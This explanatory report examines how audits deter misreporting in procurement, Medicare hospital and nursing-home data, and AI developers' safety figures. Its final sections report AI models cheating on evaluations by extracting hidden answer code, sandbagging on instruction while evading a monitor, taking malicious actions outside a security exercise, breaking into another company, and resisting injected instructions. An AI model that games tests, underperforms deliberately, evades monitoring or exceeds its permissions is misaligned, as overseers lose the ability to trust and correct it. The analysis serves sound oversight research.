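Mistakes seem to matter to officials even though formal punishment is rare. In a survey of 213 purchasing officers, fewer than a fifth thought that dismissal, demotion or criminal penalties were very likely, but 66 percent expected a reprimand. About three-quarters thought the overall consequences were at least as bad as losing 5 percent of their salary. An overseer who counted only fines would therefore underestimate the effective sanction.

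The change in procedure probably cost the public money. Contracts went more often to small, local and existing suppliers. Among the products the researchers could compare, prices rose by about 10 to 15 percent for those that had shifted substantially towards direct contracts, but these were a small part of all purchases. The effect on procedures was about half as large in the second year. The size of this effect per audit is uncertain, because being above the cutoff raised the chance of an audit only modestly.

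In the Brazilian experiment, a higher audit risk reduced corruption mainly in procedures that let officials restrict who could bid. In Chile, audits seem to have made officials use a less competitive procedure more often. The results may differ partly because the Brazilian mayors learned that an audit was more likely, while the Chilean officials saw which procedure gave auditors more to criticise.

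Gerardino and colleagues suggest several remedies. Auditors could check only a sample of the steps in an auction and look more closely at the reason given for a direct contract. They could also audit direct contracts more often. Another option is for the overseer to reduce the penalties for minor mistakes in auctions. Checking fewer steps may leave some infractions undiscovered, so the overseer has to decide how much detection to give up.

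The same problem could arise with quality indicators. If auditors check every entry in a hospital's records, they will have more chances to find a mistake when the hospital keeps detailed notes than when it writes down the minimum. A penalty for each mistake could then discourage the record-keeping that makes falsification difficult.

### What can a second audit fix?

A second auditor can correct mistakes, but the effect depends on which reports the overseer sends for a second look. The next table shows this effect for the example with *G* = 0.5 and *F* = 2, assuming that the auditors' mistakes are unrelated and that the audit rate is just high enough to keep everyone honest. Each auditor has a detection probability of 0.8 and a wrongful-finding probability of 0.1.

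| Use of a second auditor | Detection probability | Wrongful-finding probability | Audits per 100 reports, including second audits | Expected wrongful fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 36 | 0.07 |
| Must confirm every finding | 0.64 | 0.01 | 44 | 0.01 |
| Checks every report that passes | 0.96 | 0.19 | 62 | 0.12 |

Confirming findings takes a few more audits and nearly eliminates wrongful fines. Auditing passed reports again catches more liars but gives honest parties a second chance of being falsely accused. In this example, it takes more audits and harms honest parties more. Even without wrongful findings, it would take 52 audits per 100 reports, compared with 31 for a single auditor. An overseer would need it only if auditing every report once were not enough to deter lying.

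A second auditor adds nothing if they make the same mistakes as the first. Two people who read the same falsified birth weight in a German hospital's notes will both accept it. A useful second audit needs another source of information, such as a new measurement or another organisation's records.

A second auditor can expose one who takes bribes, but the second may also take a bribe, and so may a third. Kofman and Lawarree (1996) show in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* that two corruptible auditors can keep each other honest. The overseer sends both at the same time and, if their reports disagree, rewards the one with evidence and punishes the other.

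Suppose a party gains 100 if both auditors hide the truth, so it can offer each a bribe of up to 50. The overseer sets both the reward and the punishment at 60. The table shows what one auditor receives, depending on what the other does.

| This auditor's choice | If the other tells the truth | If the other lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the truth | 0 | 60 |
| Lie | 50 − 60 = −10 | 50 |

Telling the truth is better in both columns, so neither auditor takes the bribe. The overseer never has to pay the reward, because the auditors always agree. With only one auditor, the overseer would have to match the largest bribe each time, and the whole 100 could go to the auditor.

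An overseer with two auditors can save money by sending the second only occasionally and raising the punishment to compensate. Kofman and Lawarree find that this can prevent collusion if the overseer sometimes tells the second auditor their position in the sequence and the audited party doesn't know when it has done so. It doesn't prevent collusion if the auditors always know their position or never know it.

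A second auditor is needed only when the first has reported nothing wrong. An auditor who knows they are second therefore knows that the first took a bribe, and can earn the reward by exposing it. They would demand a bribe too large for the party to offer, because the party has already paid the first auditor and doesn't know what the second has been told.

This scheme also depends on keeping the two auditors from talking to each other, and repeated dealings between them make collusion more likely. It assumes that both learn the truth without error. Two honest auditors who each independently detect 80 percent of false reports will disagree about a false report 32 percent of the time. Punishing one of them after every disagreement would treat honest mistakes as bribe-taking.

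Gujarat used a milder version. The colleges that made the backchecks didn't audit such plants, so they had no clients to protect. The overseer compared each auditor's readings with the colleges' across several pollutants, so a single unlucky measurement mattered less. The least accurate auditors lost part of their pay rather than their licences. After the first year, the regulator received only summaries of the backchecks, which lacked the detail needed to punish individual plants. The backchecks were meant to make the auditors' own reports more reliable.

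## What have audits of health-care data found and changed?

Auditors in health care mostly read medical records written by the hospital they are auditing, because nobody can examine last year's patients again. In Gujarat, by contrast, an engineering college could measure a plant's smoke again a few weeks after the auditor did.

### How Medicare checks quality data

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, gives hospitals the full annual increase in their payment rates only if they report a set of quality measures, and it checks some of the figures. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2028 Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Guide* (2026) describes the current procedure. Each year CMS selects up to 200 hospitals at random and up to 200 more that meet certain warning criteria. It requests up to eight records a quarter from each hospital to check figures that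 staff compiled by reading charts. It also checks up to 32 cases a year for measures that software extracts from electronic records.

CMS compares the records with the hospital's reports and calculates how often they match. To pass, a hospital needs the upper end of a confidence interval around its match rate to reach 75 percent, which allows for the small sample. With 32 records, each either right or wrong, and an ordinary 95 percent interval, a hospital would pass if about 60 percent of its records matched. This protects honest hospitals from failing because of an unlucky sample, but it also passes some hospitals with poor data. A hospital now has to pass separately on the two kinds of measure. For the previous year, CMS (2024) had combined them into one weighted score, so good results on one kind could make up for errors in the other.

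A hospital that fails loses a quarter of the annual increase. CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) puts the increase for the year from October 2026 at 3.2 percent before an adjustment for productivity. A quarter of that is 0.8 percent of payments, or $240,000 for a hospital that receives $30 million a year from Medicare. CMS's *Supporting Statement—Part A*, a cost estimate for a related set of checks, lists 3,050 eligible hospitals, so the chance of random selection is about one in fifteen. A hospital that was certain to fail if audited would therefore expect to lose only about $16,000 a year, unless CMS also targeted it.

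Failing the check can even save a hospital money. CMS withholds 2 percent of hospitals' basic payments and returns the money according to their quality scores, but it exempts hospitals that have failed the check. A hospital that expected to earn back less than 1.2 of the 2 percentage points would lose more by passing than by failing.

Infection reports go through a separate check with a different penalty. Each year CMS cuts payments by 1 percent for the quarter of hospitals with the worst scores on infections and other harm to patients. If a hospital's infection reports fail the check, CMS can give it the worst possible score on the measures concerned. But a hospital that hid a high infection rate would probably have been in the worst quarter anyway, so it loses roughly as much money if caught as it would have lost by reporting honestly. In the earlier rule for all-or-nothing lies, the hospital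 returns its gain *G* but pays no fine *F*, so the audits can't deter lying unless CMS checks every hospital and never misses a lie. A safe hospital with careless records has more to lose, because the worst score could lead to a 1 percent cut it would otherwise have avoided.

CMS estimates that the infection checks cost the government about $7.8 million a year. The selected hospitals spend 28,800 staff hours on them, worth about $1.6 million. If CMS selects all 400 hospitals, the combined cost is around $23,000 per hospital, although some of the government's spending pays for technical support and public reporting.

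### Could these checks detect gaming?

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS Validated Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program Data* (2017) reviewed the checks that affected payments in fiscal year 2016, when one procedure still covered both treatment and infection data. CMS checked 449 hospitals, using 26,940 treatment records and 11,097 possible infections. Six hospitals failed and lost 0.6 percent of their Medicare payments.

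A pass rate of almost 99 percent is weak evidence of honest reporting, partly because CMS chose which records to check from lists the hospitals supplied. It asked each hospital to list the laboratory cultures from certain units, such as intensive care. It used the results to select up to 12 likely infections a quarter, requested the patients' records, and checked whether the hospital had reported the infections. A hospital could evade this check by leaving positive cultures off the list. If its doctors had avoided ordering cultures, even a complete list would not reveal the infections.

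The check was more likely to catch a manager who overruled the staff responsible for reporting infections, since the patient's record might still show the infection. But CMS checked only the number of infections, not the number of days patients had spent with a central line. A hospital could also lower its reported infection rate by overstating those days.

CMS made little use of its power to target suspicious hospitals. It could have added 200 hospitals to the random sample but added only 49. It chose 25 of them because they had reported fewer than half of their infections, and 14 because they had barely passed the previous year. CMS staff had also identified 96 hospitals with aberrant data patterns, but selected none of them for that reason. The HHS Office of Inspector General recommended analysing the data for signs of gaming, such as an unusual share of infections recorded as present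 on admission, and CMS agreed. Abnormal or conflicting data patterns are among CMS's targeting criteria today, but they already were in 2016, so their inclusion doesn't show that CMS now acts on them.

Only one of the 49 targeted hospitals failed the audit, even though half of them had a record of serious underreporting. Perhaps those hospitals improved after CMS caught them. The overall score combined infection and treatment data, so accurate treatment data could also have hidden continued problems with infection reports.

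### Audits of unnecessary hospital stays

There is much better evidence on how audits of payment claims affect hospitals. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) studied audits that checked whether patients had needed to be admitted. Medicare generally pays a flat amount per stay, so short stays are very profitable. In 2011, Medicare allowed four private firms, each with its own region, to reclaim payments for unnecessary stays. The firms kept 9 to 12.5 percent of what they reclaimed. Hospitals had to return the payment but didn't pay a fine.

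The firms used an algorithm to flag suspicious claims, and a nurse or medical coder then usually read the record. In 2011 these reviews found Medicare overpayments in 37 percent of cases, underpayments in 6 percent, and no error in the other 57 percent.

Shi compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a border between two regions. Simply comparing heavily and lightly audited hospitals would have been misleading, because the firms looked for hospitals that were likely to have made mistakes. For example, the audit rate was 1.44 percent at one hospital in Oklahoma and averaged 5.42 percent at its neighbours in Kansas, where a different firm did the audits. To avoid relying on the firms' reasons for choosing a particular hospital, she predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rates at other hospitals in the same state. Neighbouring hospitals had followed similar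 trends before 2011, which supports the comparison.

An audit rate one percentage point higher in 2011 reduced admissions by 1.1 percent that year and 1.9 percent the next. The reduction persisted after Medicare scaled back the audits. Medicare saved $24 to $29 for every dollar it spent on auditing, and 89 percent of the savings from additional audits came from stays that hospitals no longer provided, rather than from reclaimed payments. Shi estimates total savings of about $9.3 billion from 2011 to 2015, but this figure requires strong assumptions because the hospitals near the borders were smaller and more rural than average.

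For every $1,000 that Medicare saved through the audits, hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration, while Medicare spent about $40 on the audits. An overseer that ignores the hospitals' costs will therefore audit too much. Most of the hospitals' spending came in the first year, and some of it paid for software that compares a patient's record with the insurer's rules for admission. This software may remain useful after the audits end.

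The worst outcome for a hospital was having to return the payment, but by the time of an audit it had already paid for the patient's care. This may explain why hospitals responded so strongly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stay brings in $10,000 and costs the hospital $8,000. The hospital gains $2,000 if it keeps the payment and loses $8,000 if it doesn't, so an unnecessary stay stops being profitable once the chance of losing the payment reaches 20 percent. At the programme's peak the firms audited only 4 percent of all admissions, but the chance of losing the payment was presumably much higher for short stays with suspicious diagnoses. Having to return the extra payment would deter false diagnosis codes far less, because they cost almost nothing to add.

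To examine whether fewer admissions harmed patients who needed care, Shi used a 2013 rule that stopped the firms from questioning stays that lasted past two midnights. A patient who reaches the emergency department just after midnight has to stay almost a day longer to pass two midnights than one who arrives just before. Hospitals in Florida responded by admitting fewer patients who arrived after midnight. Those with moderately severe conditions were up to 25 percent less likely to be admitted, but no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. This is reassuring, but the data did not include deaths outside hospital or milder harm.

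Hospitals could also have evaded the rule by recording an earlier arrival time or by keeping patients for a second night. Shi found no increase in recorded arrivals just before midnight. Staff record the arrival time as soon as a patient walks in, so someone would have to change it deliberately. Shi couldn't directly observe how long patients who came after midnight stayed, but they didn't receive more procedures or have higher charges.

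An unnecessary hospital stay still took place, so Shi's results show how audits affect treatment decisions and billing, but not whether audits also make reports of quality more accurate.

### A diagnosis that improved a safety measure

A false diagnosis can make care look safer than it is. Medicare publishes the share of each nursing home's long-stay residents who receive antipsychotic drugs, because homes have sometimes used these drugs to sedate people with dementia. The measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, for whom the drugs are a standard treatment. A home can therefore lower its published rate without giving fewer drugs, by falsely recording that residents have schizophrenia.

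The inspector general's office compared these reports with Medicare bills in *CMS Could Improve the Data It Uses To Monitor Antipsychotic Drugs in Nursing Homes* (2021). For almost a third of the residents whom homes reported as having schizophrenia in 2018, Medicare had received no bill for any service with that diagnosis. A missing bill doesn't prove the diagnosis was false, since a resident may not have needed separate treatment. But schizophrenia rarely begins in old age, so an auditor has good reason to ask for the psychiatric records.

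CMS began such audits in January 2023. If it finds a pattern of inaccurate coding, it cuts the home's rating for quality measures to one star for six months, which also lowers the overall rating. It also hides the home's antipsychotic figure for a year. A home that admits to errors before the audit can receive a lighter penalty. This penalty fits the offence better than the one for hospital infections, because a home that is caught ends up with a worse rating than an honest report would usually have given it.

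More accurate coding doesn't necessarily mean less sedation. In 2022, the inspector general's office reported that nursing homes' use of anticonvulsants had risen between 2011 and 2019, while CMS was trying to reduce the use of antipsychotics. The share of long-stay residents receiving some kind of psychotropic drug stayed at about 80 percent. Some residents may have needed anticonvulsants for other reasons, but the pattern is what one would expect if homes had switched to drugs that the measure didn't cover. These figures predate the audits, so they can't show whether the audits helped residents or led to further switching.

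### Auditing private insurers' diagnoses

CMS also audits the private insurers in Medicare Advantage, which receive more money for customers with more serious diagnoses. It selects a sample of customers and asks the insurer for medical records that support their diagnoses. According to CMS, its audits of payments for 2011 to 2013 found overpayments of 5 to 8 percent.

In May 2025 CMS announced plans to audit all of the roughly 550 eligible contracts each year instead of about 60, and to review up to 200 records per contract instead of 35. To do this, it planned to increase its staff of medical coders from 40 to about 2,000.

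How much audits deter insurers depends heavily on what insurers have to repay. Suppose a contract covers 50,000 people, and CMS finds an average overpayment of $100 among the 200 it samples. If the insurer has to repay only the errors in the sample, it owes $20,000. If CMS applies the average to everyone under the contract, the insurer owes $5 million. Even an audit every year would hardly discourage false diagnoses if insurers repaid only the errors in the sample.

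A 2023 federal rule allowed CMS to make the larger calculation for payments from 2018 onwards. The insurer Humana challenged the rule, and in September 2025 a federal court in Texas struck it down because CMS had not given insurers proper notice of its reasoning. The decision did not settle whether the calculation was fair. Insurers argue that CMS sets their payments using data from traditional Medicare, which also contain unsupported diagnoses, so they would be underpaid if they had to meet a stricter standard.

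### Which records should auditors check?

A random sample can show how common errors are, while a targeted one should find more errors per audit. In the CMS checks for 2016, five of the 400 randomly selected hospitals failed (1.25 percent), compared with one of the 49 targeted hospitals (2 percent). With so few failures, the comparison can't show whether targeting worked. The Medicare firms that reviewed hospital stays found overpayments in more than a third of the records they read, but they had selected suspicious claims, so that rate reveals little about the claims they didn't review.

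Targeting can also burden honest hospitals. If CMS looks for unusually low infection rates, it will find hospitals that hide infections along with some that are very good at preventing them. An infection check takes a hospital 64 to 80 staff hours a year, which seems tolerable if honest hospitals seldom fail.

Even a random sample may overstate how accurate reports usually are, because hospitals can learn of their selection while they can still correct their data. CMS's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2029 Inpatient Hospitals Selected Randomly for Validation* (2026) announced the latest random sample on 12 June 2026. The checks cover data for all of 2026, and hospitals typically have four and a half months after a quarter ends to correct what they submit. The selected hospitals could therefore still revise their figures for January to March, which may make their data more accurate than data from hospitals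 that CMS didn't select.

Incomplete records also limit what a record review can establish. In *NHS waiting times for elective care in England* (2014), the National Audit Office, which audits public spending in the United Kingdom, checked the recorded waiting times of 650 orthopaedic patients at seven hospital trusts. It found that 281 were correct and documented, while 167 contained at least one error. For the other 202, the trusts lacked the evidence to show whether the recorded time was right. An overseer that treated such times as correct would reward trusts for keeping poor records. The errors made some waits look too short and others too long, which suggests that many were unintentional, though the review could not establish motives.

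Comparing reports with another organisation's data avoids some of these problems. For example, investigators used hospital bills to find falls that nursing homes had not reported. This works well for a broken hip, which usually leads to a hospital bill, but less well for an infection that begins and ends in the same hospital. CMS told the HHS Office of Inspector General that hospital bills contained too few infections to identify unusual hospitals. Its staff expected to find odd patterns more easily in the detailed patient data that hospitals send to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, but those data also come from the hospitals being checked.

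None of these audits shows whether checking quality reports makes patients safer. CMS could test this because its audit programme already chooses some hospitals at random. It could compare later infection rates at those hospitals with rates at hospitals that weren't selected, using an independent laboratory to test a sample of patients in both groups. Infections are rare, so CMS would probably have to combine several years of data to detect a moderate effect. Outside researchers would find this comparison difficult because CMS's published list doesn't distinguish randomly selected hospitals from targeted ones.

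## How much can AI developers' own safety figures be shaped?

Auditors can retest last year's AI model if the developer has kept it and gives them access. This should make AI safety figures easier to check than hospital infection rates, since auditors can't retest last year's patients. But test results depend heavily on the setup, so two honest testers can get very different figures for the same model. A developer may therefore be able to get the figure it prefers by choosing the setup, without falsifying anything.

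### Five kinds of figure

Developers publish many of their safety figures in a *system card*, a document that accompanies a new model. The table sorts the figures by which kind of error would help the developer. The last column contains inferences.

| Figure | Error that helps the developer | What it would take |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capability, compared with a threshold | Too low | Poor instructions, few attempts or short runs |
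| Rate of harmful or deceptive behaviour | Too low | Easy scenarios or a lenient grader |
| Share of attacks that safeguards block | Too high | Old, weak or few attacks |
| Security of the model and its training | Overstated | Confident wording, since there is often no number |
| Incidents | Too few, too mild or too late | Silence, unless someone outside has noticed |

Altering a test result is risky because colleagues can usually see the logs, but choosing an easier test requires no lie. In the illustrative model, *k* is therefore probably high for altered results and low for convenient choices. As with other selective measurement, *d* is also low for convenient choices.

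Developers can sometimes gain from making a model look dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" on the company's own scale for cyberattack capability, which obliges OpenAI to add safeguards even for internal use. Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts watched the model break into the official release of a widely used browser. OpenAI thus reached a more alarming conclusion than Irregular's tests alone would have supported. It may have been cautious, but it also offers advanced cyber capabilities to approved defenders, and a reputation for strength helps attract them.

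### Why a low score deserves more suspicion

A model can't easily break into a browser unless it knows how, but a model that knows how can still fail for many reasons, such as too little time or missing tools. OpenAI acknowledges part of this by calling its capability results a lower bound, because better instructions, more training or longer runs might reveal more capability. This suggests, though OpenAI doesn't say so, that a developer could keep a model's results below a danger threshold by testing it less thoroughly.

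The illustrative model assumes that falsification always costs something, but a developer can also understate a capability by testing less thoroughly, which saves money. If *s* is the saving per unit of understatement, the developer's best choice of *m* is (*b* + *s* − *a·d·f*)/*k*. With *b* = 1, *k* = 2 and an expected penalty of 0.4, as in the first example, a hypothetical saving of 0.2 raises *m* from 0.3 to 0.4. With the same *s* and *k*, a developer that gained nothing from a low score and faced no audits would still understate the capability by 0.1, because thorough tests are expensive.

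A low score can also come from an unintended fault in the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that an AI system must learn by playing, without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company was surprised when GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI found that the test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products keep the reasoning and summarise old material. With those settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

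OpenAI had a good reason to look for this fault, because the low score made its model look bad. A developer whose model does badly on a test of dangerous biology has less reason to look. Faults that reduce scores may therefore persist longer in tests of dangerous abilities than in other ability tests, even if everyone is honest.

Astra's score of zero on one of OpenAI's biology tests is hard to interpret. Each task contained five proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target, and OpenAI had treated a score of 30 percent as a sign of concern. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6 percent. Picking one protein at random would be right 20 percent of the time. OpenAI hadn't told the models how many proteins would bind, so they may have picked none or several, but a score of zero is weak evidence that Astra knows less biology than its predecessor. OpenAI has retired the test, partly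 because some unfinished versions of the model had worked out the number of binders from a variable name in the software, which could have raised scores.

A deliberately low score may be hard to recognise from the answers. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. OpenAI then removed the instruction from the record and gave the rest to the first stage of its usual monitoring system, which caught almost none of the underperformance. The experiment was meant to study what a model might do, but a developer could add the same instruction. An auditor would therefore need to see the full instructions as well as the answers.

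High scores can mislead too, though usually less. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thinks familiarity with old flaws may have inflated this result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled another published flaw and used that instead. The attack worked, so the score reflected a real ability, though not quite the one the test was meant to measure.

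### How far honest choices move a figure

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden code containing details of the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR treats the attempts in which the model cheated.

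| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Excluding such attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the general trend and partly on other test scores OpenAI had shared. An outside evaluation can therefore depend on the developer's own figures.

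The choice of test software, or *harness*, had a similarly large effect on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the test, gives results for two harnesses. The standard one is the same for all developers' models and keeps only the notes the model itself writes. The other uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long records.

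| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize publishes scores from both harnesses because the standard one allows a fair comparison between models, while the other shows how well a model performs with the tools built for it. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many reports, including TNW's own earlier coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the standard harness. Astra's best score on the standard harness was 62.7 percent.

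These capability figures come from outside testers and are not evidence that anyone falsified a safety figure. But a developer has to make similar choices when it tests its own model, and some of them determine whether the model crosses a danger threshold. In one OpenAI test, where the threshold was 80 percent, Astra refused to answer many of the 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge.

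| Treatment of refusals | Score | Above the threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as wrong | 63% (38 of 60) | No |
| Left out | 86% (38 of 44) | Yes |
| Count as right | 90% (54 of 60) | Yes |

OpenAI reported the first and last scores and relied on the last, which is the most cautious. The middle score is a calculation that assumes none of the refusals had already been counted as correct. It follows the rule used by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Relying on the last score put Astra above the threshold on three of four such tests instead of two. This probably had little consequence for OpenAI, because the company had already put GPT-5.6 Sol in the same risk category.

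OpenAI also sets the thresholds. For three new tests of more advanced biology, it chose them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it describes the choice as difficult. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, Astra scored 0.40, below the threshold of 0.60. It would have exceeded a threshold of 0.35, which would have been harder to defend, but the scale has no natural break that would exclude that choice.

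Rates of bad behaviour depend on what counts as bad. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' programming tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had an AI monitor grade the results. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063 percent of Astra's runs and minor misbehaviour in 13.62 percent. Astra had 53 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol but only 30 percent fewer minor ones. OpenAI's launch summary mentions the serious flags, which matter more but are rare, with 34 for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

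The instructions given to a model can affect its safety figures as much as the grading does. In simulated office work, Astra caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases, in 3.4 percent of runs, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 18.8 percent. With instructions on when to ask for permission, which OpenAI includes by default for users, the rates were 3.0 and 8.0 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was therefore more than five times Astra's without these instructions, but less than three times with them.

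Figures for safeguards depend on how many tries an attacker gets. OpenAI found that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in outside material. If the attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed at least once about 3 percent of the time, compared with 0.21 percent for a single try.

The choice of attacks also affects comparisons with older models. On a fixed set of prompts seeking high-risk biological help, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent and Astra refused 97.3 percent. OpenAI says it selected prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so the older model was bound to do badly. It took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data, to test whether Astra could refuse attacks beyond those used in its training.

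### Which claims have outsiders confirmed?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven main claims about Astra. Most are favourable, including that Astra is harder to manipulate and better *aligned*, meaning it more reliably does what its developer and users intend. The one unfavourable claim is that Astra's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before acting, has become less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

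OpenAI's system card includes outside testers' measurements of some related behaviour. In the table, the first percentage in each pair is for GPT-5.6 Sol and the second is for Astra.

| Behaviour | OpenAI's figures | Outside figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resists hidden instructions | Resisted 96.23% and 99.79% of attacks | Gray Swan succeeded within 15 attempts in 27.0% and 8.5% of cases |
| Refuses dangerous biology requests | Safe answers to 94.3% and 99.8% of the most severe requests | SecureBio counted refusals of 66.2% and 82.9% |
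| Avoids dishonest or forbidden actions | Attacked a forbidden system in 55.4% and 0% of runs | Apollo Research saw false data labels in 36% and 0.17% of runs |
| Controls its own chain of thought | Followed instructions about it in 16.1% and 60.9% of cases | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 48% and 93% |

The outside testers and OpenAI found changes in the same direction in every row, but the levels often differ. SecureBio's 82.9 percent and OpenAI's 99.8 percent can both be right, because SecureBio used different requests and counted refusals, while OpenAI counted any safe answer. Still, a reader shouldn't expect Astra to refuse 99.8 percent of all dangerous requests.

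Some of the confirmation is also weak. Apollo Research had three days for its tests and does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) warn more generally, in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

AISI found a problem that OpenAI's own tests of forbidden actions had not shown. AISI gave Astra a difficult security exercise in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as adding harmful code to other people's software. When the rules excluded the internet more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs. A developer that tested only with the more explicit rules could honestly report a rate of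 0.4 percent instead of 12 percent.

AISI's comparison of Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't support OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, Astra had completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of AISI's runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent. Part of the difference may be skill, because a weaker model can attempt an attack and fail to complete it.

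OpenAI's unfavourable claim about the chain of thought is easier to believe, since the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. AISI confirmed that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but didn't test whether Astra evades monitors.

The effort put into a search also affects the results. Four private firms looked for ways around Astra's safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's automated search, with access to the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, found new ways to get help with attacks. OpenAI then added protections against these methods.

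Outside testers may not be free to publish everything they learn. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check only for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. METR had accepted the same condition for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When testers under such agreements report no problems, this is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than when testers who can publish freely report none.

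Other claims are harder for outsiders to check. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that its own models had made the ratings. It isn't clear whether Anthropic would want to overstate or understate this figure. A high share makes Claude look more capable, but a low one makes it easier to argue that research automation is still far from a danger threshold. Even if Anthropic has no preference, its models may misjudge their own work in ways that people wouldn't.

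Security claims often contain no figure to check. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to better isolate its training systems and improve its monitoring. According to the system card, OpenAI also now encrypts saved versions of Astra and has tightened access to them. The public account sensibly leaves out details that could help attackers, but without them readers can't judge how well the protections work. An exaggerated claim would take little effort to write, and outsiders might discover the exaggeration only after a break-in.

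### Late reports of incidents

A developer chooses when to run a test, but an incident has a fixed date and may affect people outside the company. A fully accurate report can still mislead if it comes late, because users and regulators have meanwhile acted as though nothing had happened. The developer may gain a lot from a short delay, for example if it is about to release a product.

A late incident report may reflect slow detection rather than concealment. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July. According to reports in August, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. To separate slow detection from slow disclosure, an overseer needs to know when an incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the developer told others, a problem that test scores don't raise in the same way.

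Slow detection can still be the developer's fault, since developers decide how closely to monitor their systems. A developer that does little monitoring will find few incidents, like a hospital that takes few blood samples. OpenAI now monitors outside use of Astra for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, but the system doesn't cover one of the company's programming interfaces. It also can't connect separate steps into a complete record for some requests on another interface. An incident count from this system would miss some cases even if OpenAI reported everything it found.

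A developer can much more easily leave an incident inside its own systems out of its reports than hide one that a victim has already noticed. METR was reassured that OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and that OpenAI had told METR about these incidents. It would be more concerned if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. An overseer that rewarded developers for reporting few incidents would discourage the openness that METR valued.

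### Is there evidence of deliberate falsification?

None of the outside testers discussed here reported that a developer had falsified a safety figure. This is only modestly reassuring, because the testers mainly tested the models and did not compare the developers' published figures with internal logs. The earlier dispute over Anthropic's threshold for automated research was also about judgement rather than altered data.

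OpenAI has revised its system card for Astra several times and lists the changes with dates. It corrected health scores affected by a misconfigured test. It also removed a chart from the section on how often its models reason about being graded or monitored, saying this was to reduce confusion. OpenAI probably would not have announced the removal if it had wanted to hide it, though a suspicious reader might see the removal as selective.

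Other revisions made the card more cautious or changed the figures for the older model. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning that a model with no failures in its tests may still fail elsewhere. The claim of better alignment appears in the shorter *Safety overview* without this warning. On 22 September OpenAI published results from slightly updated versions of several tests. The share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a blocked action rose from 5 to 7.3 percent, while Astra's stayed at zero. This made Astra's improvement look larger, but nothing suggests that OpenAI updated the test for this reason.

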